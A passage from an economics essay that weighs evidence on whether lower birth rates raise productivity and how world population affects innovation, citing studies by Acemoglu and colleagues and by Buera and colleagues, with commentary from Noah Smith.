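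Data on countries seem to show the opposite. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, compared birth rates in 107 countries in 1950 with economic growth from 1970 to 2020. One fewer birth per 100 people per year in 1950 was associated with about 26% (23 log points) higher output per worker in 2020. They count everyone aged 20 to 70 as a worker, employed or not.

They used birth rates because economic growth can itself change the size of the workforce. Rich places, for example, attract migrants and have better health care. Babies born in 1950 only reached working age around 1970, and countries with higher birth rates did not grow more slowly before then.

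The researchers made a similar comparison between 722 local labour markets in the United States. The table shows, in log points, how much higher output per worker or wages were with a birth rate one point lower. Standard errors are in brackets. The basic estimates adjust for starting income and the numbers of younger and older workers. The full estimates also adjust for education, urbanisation and region and, in the United States, for employment in manufacturing and farming.

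| Comparison | Basic estimate | Full estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Countries, output per worker over 50 years | 23 (11) | 4 (12) |
| Countries, output per worker over two 25-year periods | 22 (5) | 11 (6) |
| US local areas, wages over 60 years | 15 (4) | 7 (2) |

The economics blogger Noah Smith considers the falling estimates a warning sign. If education, urbanisation and region explain much of the pattern, unmeasured differences, such as the quality of institutions, may explain more of it. The full estimate of 4 log points is too imprecise to either support a substantial effect or rule one out.

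Acemoglu and colleagues found no significant relationship between birth rates and total output. Their best estimate is almost exactly zero, but for a country with a birth rate one point lower, the 95% confidence interval runs from 22% less total output to 30% more. Smith rightly objects to describing this as evidence that lower birth rates do no harm.

### Why scarce workers might raise productivity

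Acemoglu and colleagues think that a shortage of young workers leads firms to adopt machines that replace them, and inventors to design more such machines. A birth rate one point lower reduces the working-age population by about 16 log points fifty years later. Labour earns around 60% of output, so the direct loss of output is 9.6 log points (16 × 0.6). Total factor productivity rose by 15 log points over the same period, more than enough to offset that loss.

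This is weaker evidence for the mechanism than it appears, because TFP would also rise if countries with low birth rates had better governments. Data on technology give more direct support. Countries with lower birth rates exported a larger share of high-tech goods, and computing and communications made up more of their patents. They also tended to have a larger share of automation patents, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first decade.

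The study used deaths in the Second World War in 31 countries to test whether a smaller population or fewer young people mattered. Civilian deaths reduced the population at all ages, while military deaths mostly removed young men. Losing 1% of the pre-war population as soldiers was associated with output per person 9.1 log points higher in 1985. Losing 1% as civilians was associated with output per person 3.6 log points lower, but this estimate was not statistically significant. In the 18 countries with data on age, output per person was 4.5 log points higher for military deaths and 4.6 lower for civilian deaths, and only the civilian estimate was clearly significant.

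With so few countries, other consequences of the war could easily affect these results. For example, states that lost many soldiers may have rebuilt more of their industry after 1945. Still, the pattern fits the researchers' view that a scarcity of young workers raises productivity but a smaller population does not.

If they are right, their finding matters little for the question Eden and Kuruc ask. A population that has been stable for a long time has about as many births as deaths, so the share of young people would be similar at 5 billion and at 10 billion. Young workers are unusually scarce only while birth rates are low enough for the population to shrink, or for a few decades afterwards.

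Future declines may also be much steeper than those in the data. Smith quotes the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, who calculates that a country whose women average 1.56 children keeps about 40% of its population after a century, but only about 3.5% if they average 0.75. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that technology will respond to such rapid change as it has in the past. According to MIT's summary of their work, China's working-age population may fall from a peak of 1 billion to around 300 million by 2100.

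### Where inventions come from

Most countries, like Taiwan, rely heavily on inventions from elsewhere. *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the date and place of 54,079 innovations from English Wikipedia, ranging from prehistoric hunting weapons to the technology of 1999. Over the last three centuries, one or two countries with less than 10% of the world's population produced half of all innovations. Britain led during the Industrial Revolution, and the United States had overtaken it by the early twentieth century.

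English Wikipedia might exaggerate the achievements of English-speaking countries. To check, the researchers compared their counts with patent applications from 1970 to 1999. English-speaking countries did not have systematically more Wikipedia innovations than their patents would suggest. This is reassuring about those decades, but the check does not cover earlier centuries.

Among 17 advanced economies since 1870, population size explained little of the difference in innovations per person. Countries have also become rich without inventing much. Between 1950 and 2000, output per person rose about sixfold in China and elevenfold in Japan, although both produced few innovations relative to their populations.

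Buera and colleagues then examined growth after periods of rapid innovation. A country's growth followed its own innovations more closely before 1900 than in the twentieth century, when innovation in the leading country became a stronger predictor of growth elsewhere. The second finding needs caution because every other country has the same leader at any given time. Anything else that raised growth around the world during the leader's inventive periods, such as freer trade, could produce the same pattern.

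Ideas do not reach everyone equally. Growth in the poorest countries responded less to the leading country's innovations than growth in the richest countries did. In the model Buera and colleagues fitted to the data, barriers to adopting foreign technology explain nearly nine tenths of the variation in output per person between countries by 1900.

### Why comparisons between countries miss the effect

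Acemoglu and colleagues describe their results as inconsistent with models in which larger populations drive growth. That conclusion would follow if each country used only its own ideas, but when ideas cross borders, the results are compatible with a large benefit from a larger world population.

Imagine 100 countries of equal size, in which everyone can use every idea and λ/β is one third. If one country's population halves, the world loses 0.5% of its researchers, and the stock of ideas ends up 0.17% smaller in all 100 countries. Comparing the shrinking country with the other 99 would therefore show only local effects, such as more land per person or faster adoption of robots, and not the effect of having fewer ideas.

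If all 100 populations halve, the stock of ideas ends up 21% smaller everywhere. A comparison between countries would not reveal this loss, because they would all have lost the same ideas. Acemoglu and colleagues' equation includes a separate term for changes that all countries share, so any such loss would be counted in that term.

Labour-saving technology can spread in the same way. Smith points out that a company can patent a robot in Boston and put it to work in Gary, Indiana. A country with few young workers can likewise import machines designed elsewhere. If every country has few young people, firms everywhere have more reason to want such machines, but there are fewer people to invent them.

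Comparing countries is more informative about ideas when ideas spread slowly between them, because a shrinking country then loses more of the technology it would have used. But such comparisons can neither prove nor refute that a larger world population raises incomes. Kremer's comparisons of the whole world over time and of isolated regions are better suited to that question, though the results of both could have other explanations.

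Because innovation is concentrated, the effect of population change also depends on where it happens. Suppose one country does a third of the world's research. If its population and research both halve, the world loses a sixth of its research, and with λ/β at one third the stock of ideas ends up 6% smaller everywhere. The same fall in population in a country that does no research would leave the stock unchanged. Eden and Kuruc's calculation avoids this problem by assuming that population rises by the same percentage everywhere, but the United Nations expects populations to level off and then fall on every continent except Africa and North America in the second half of this century. How much future population growth adds to the world's ideas will therefore depend heavily on how many young Africans get the education and jobs they need to do research.
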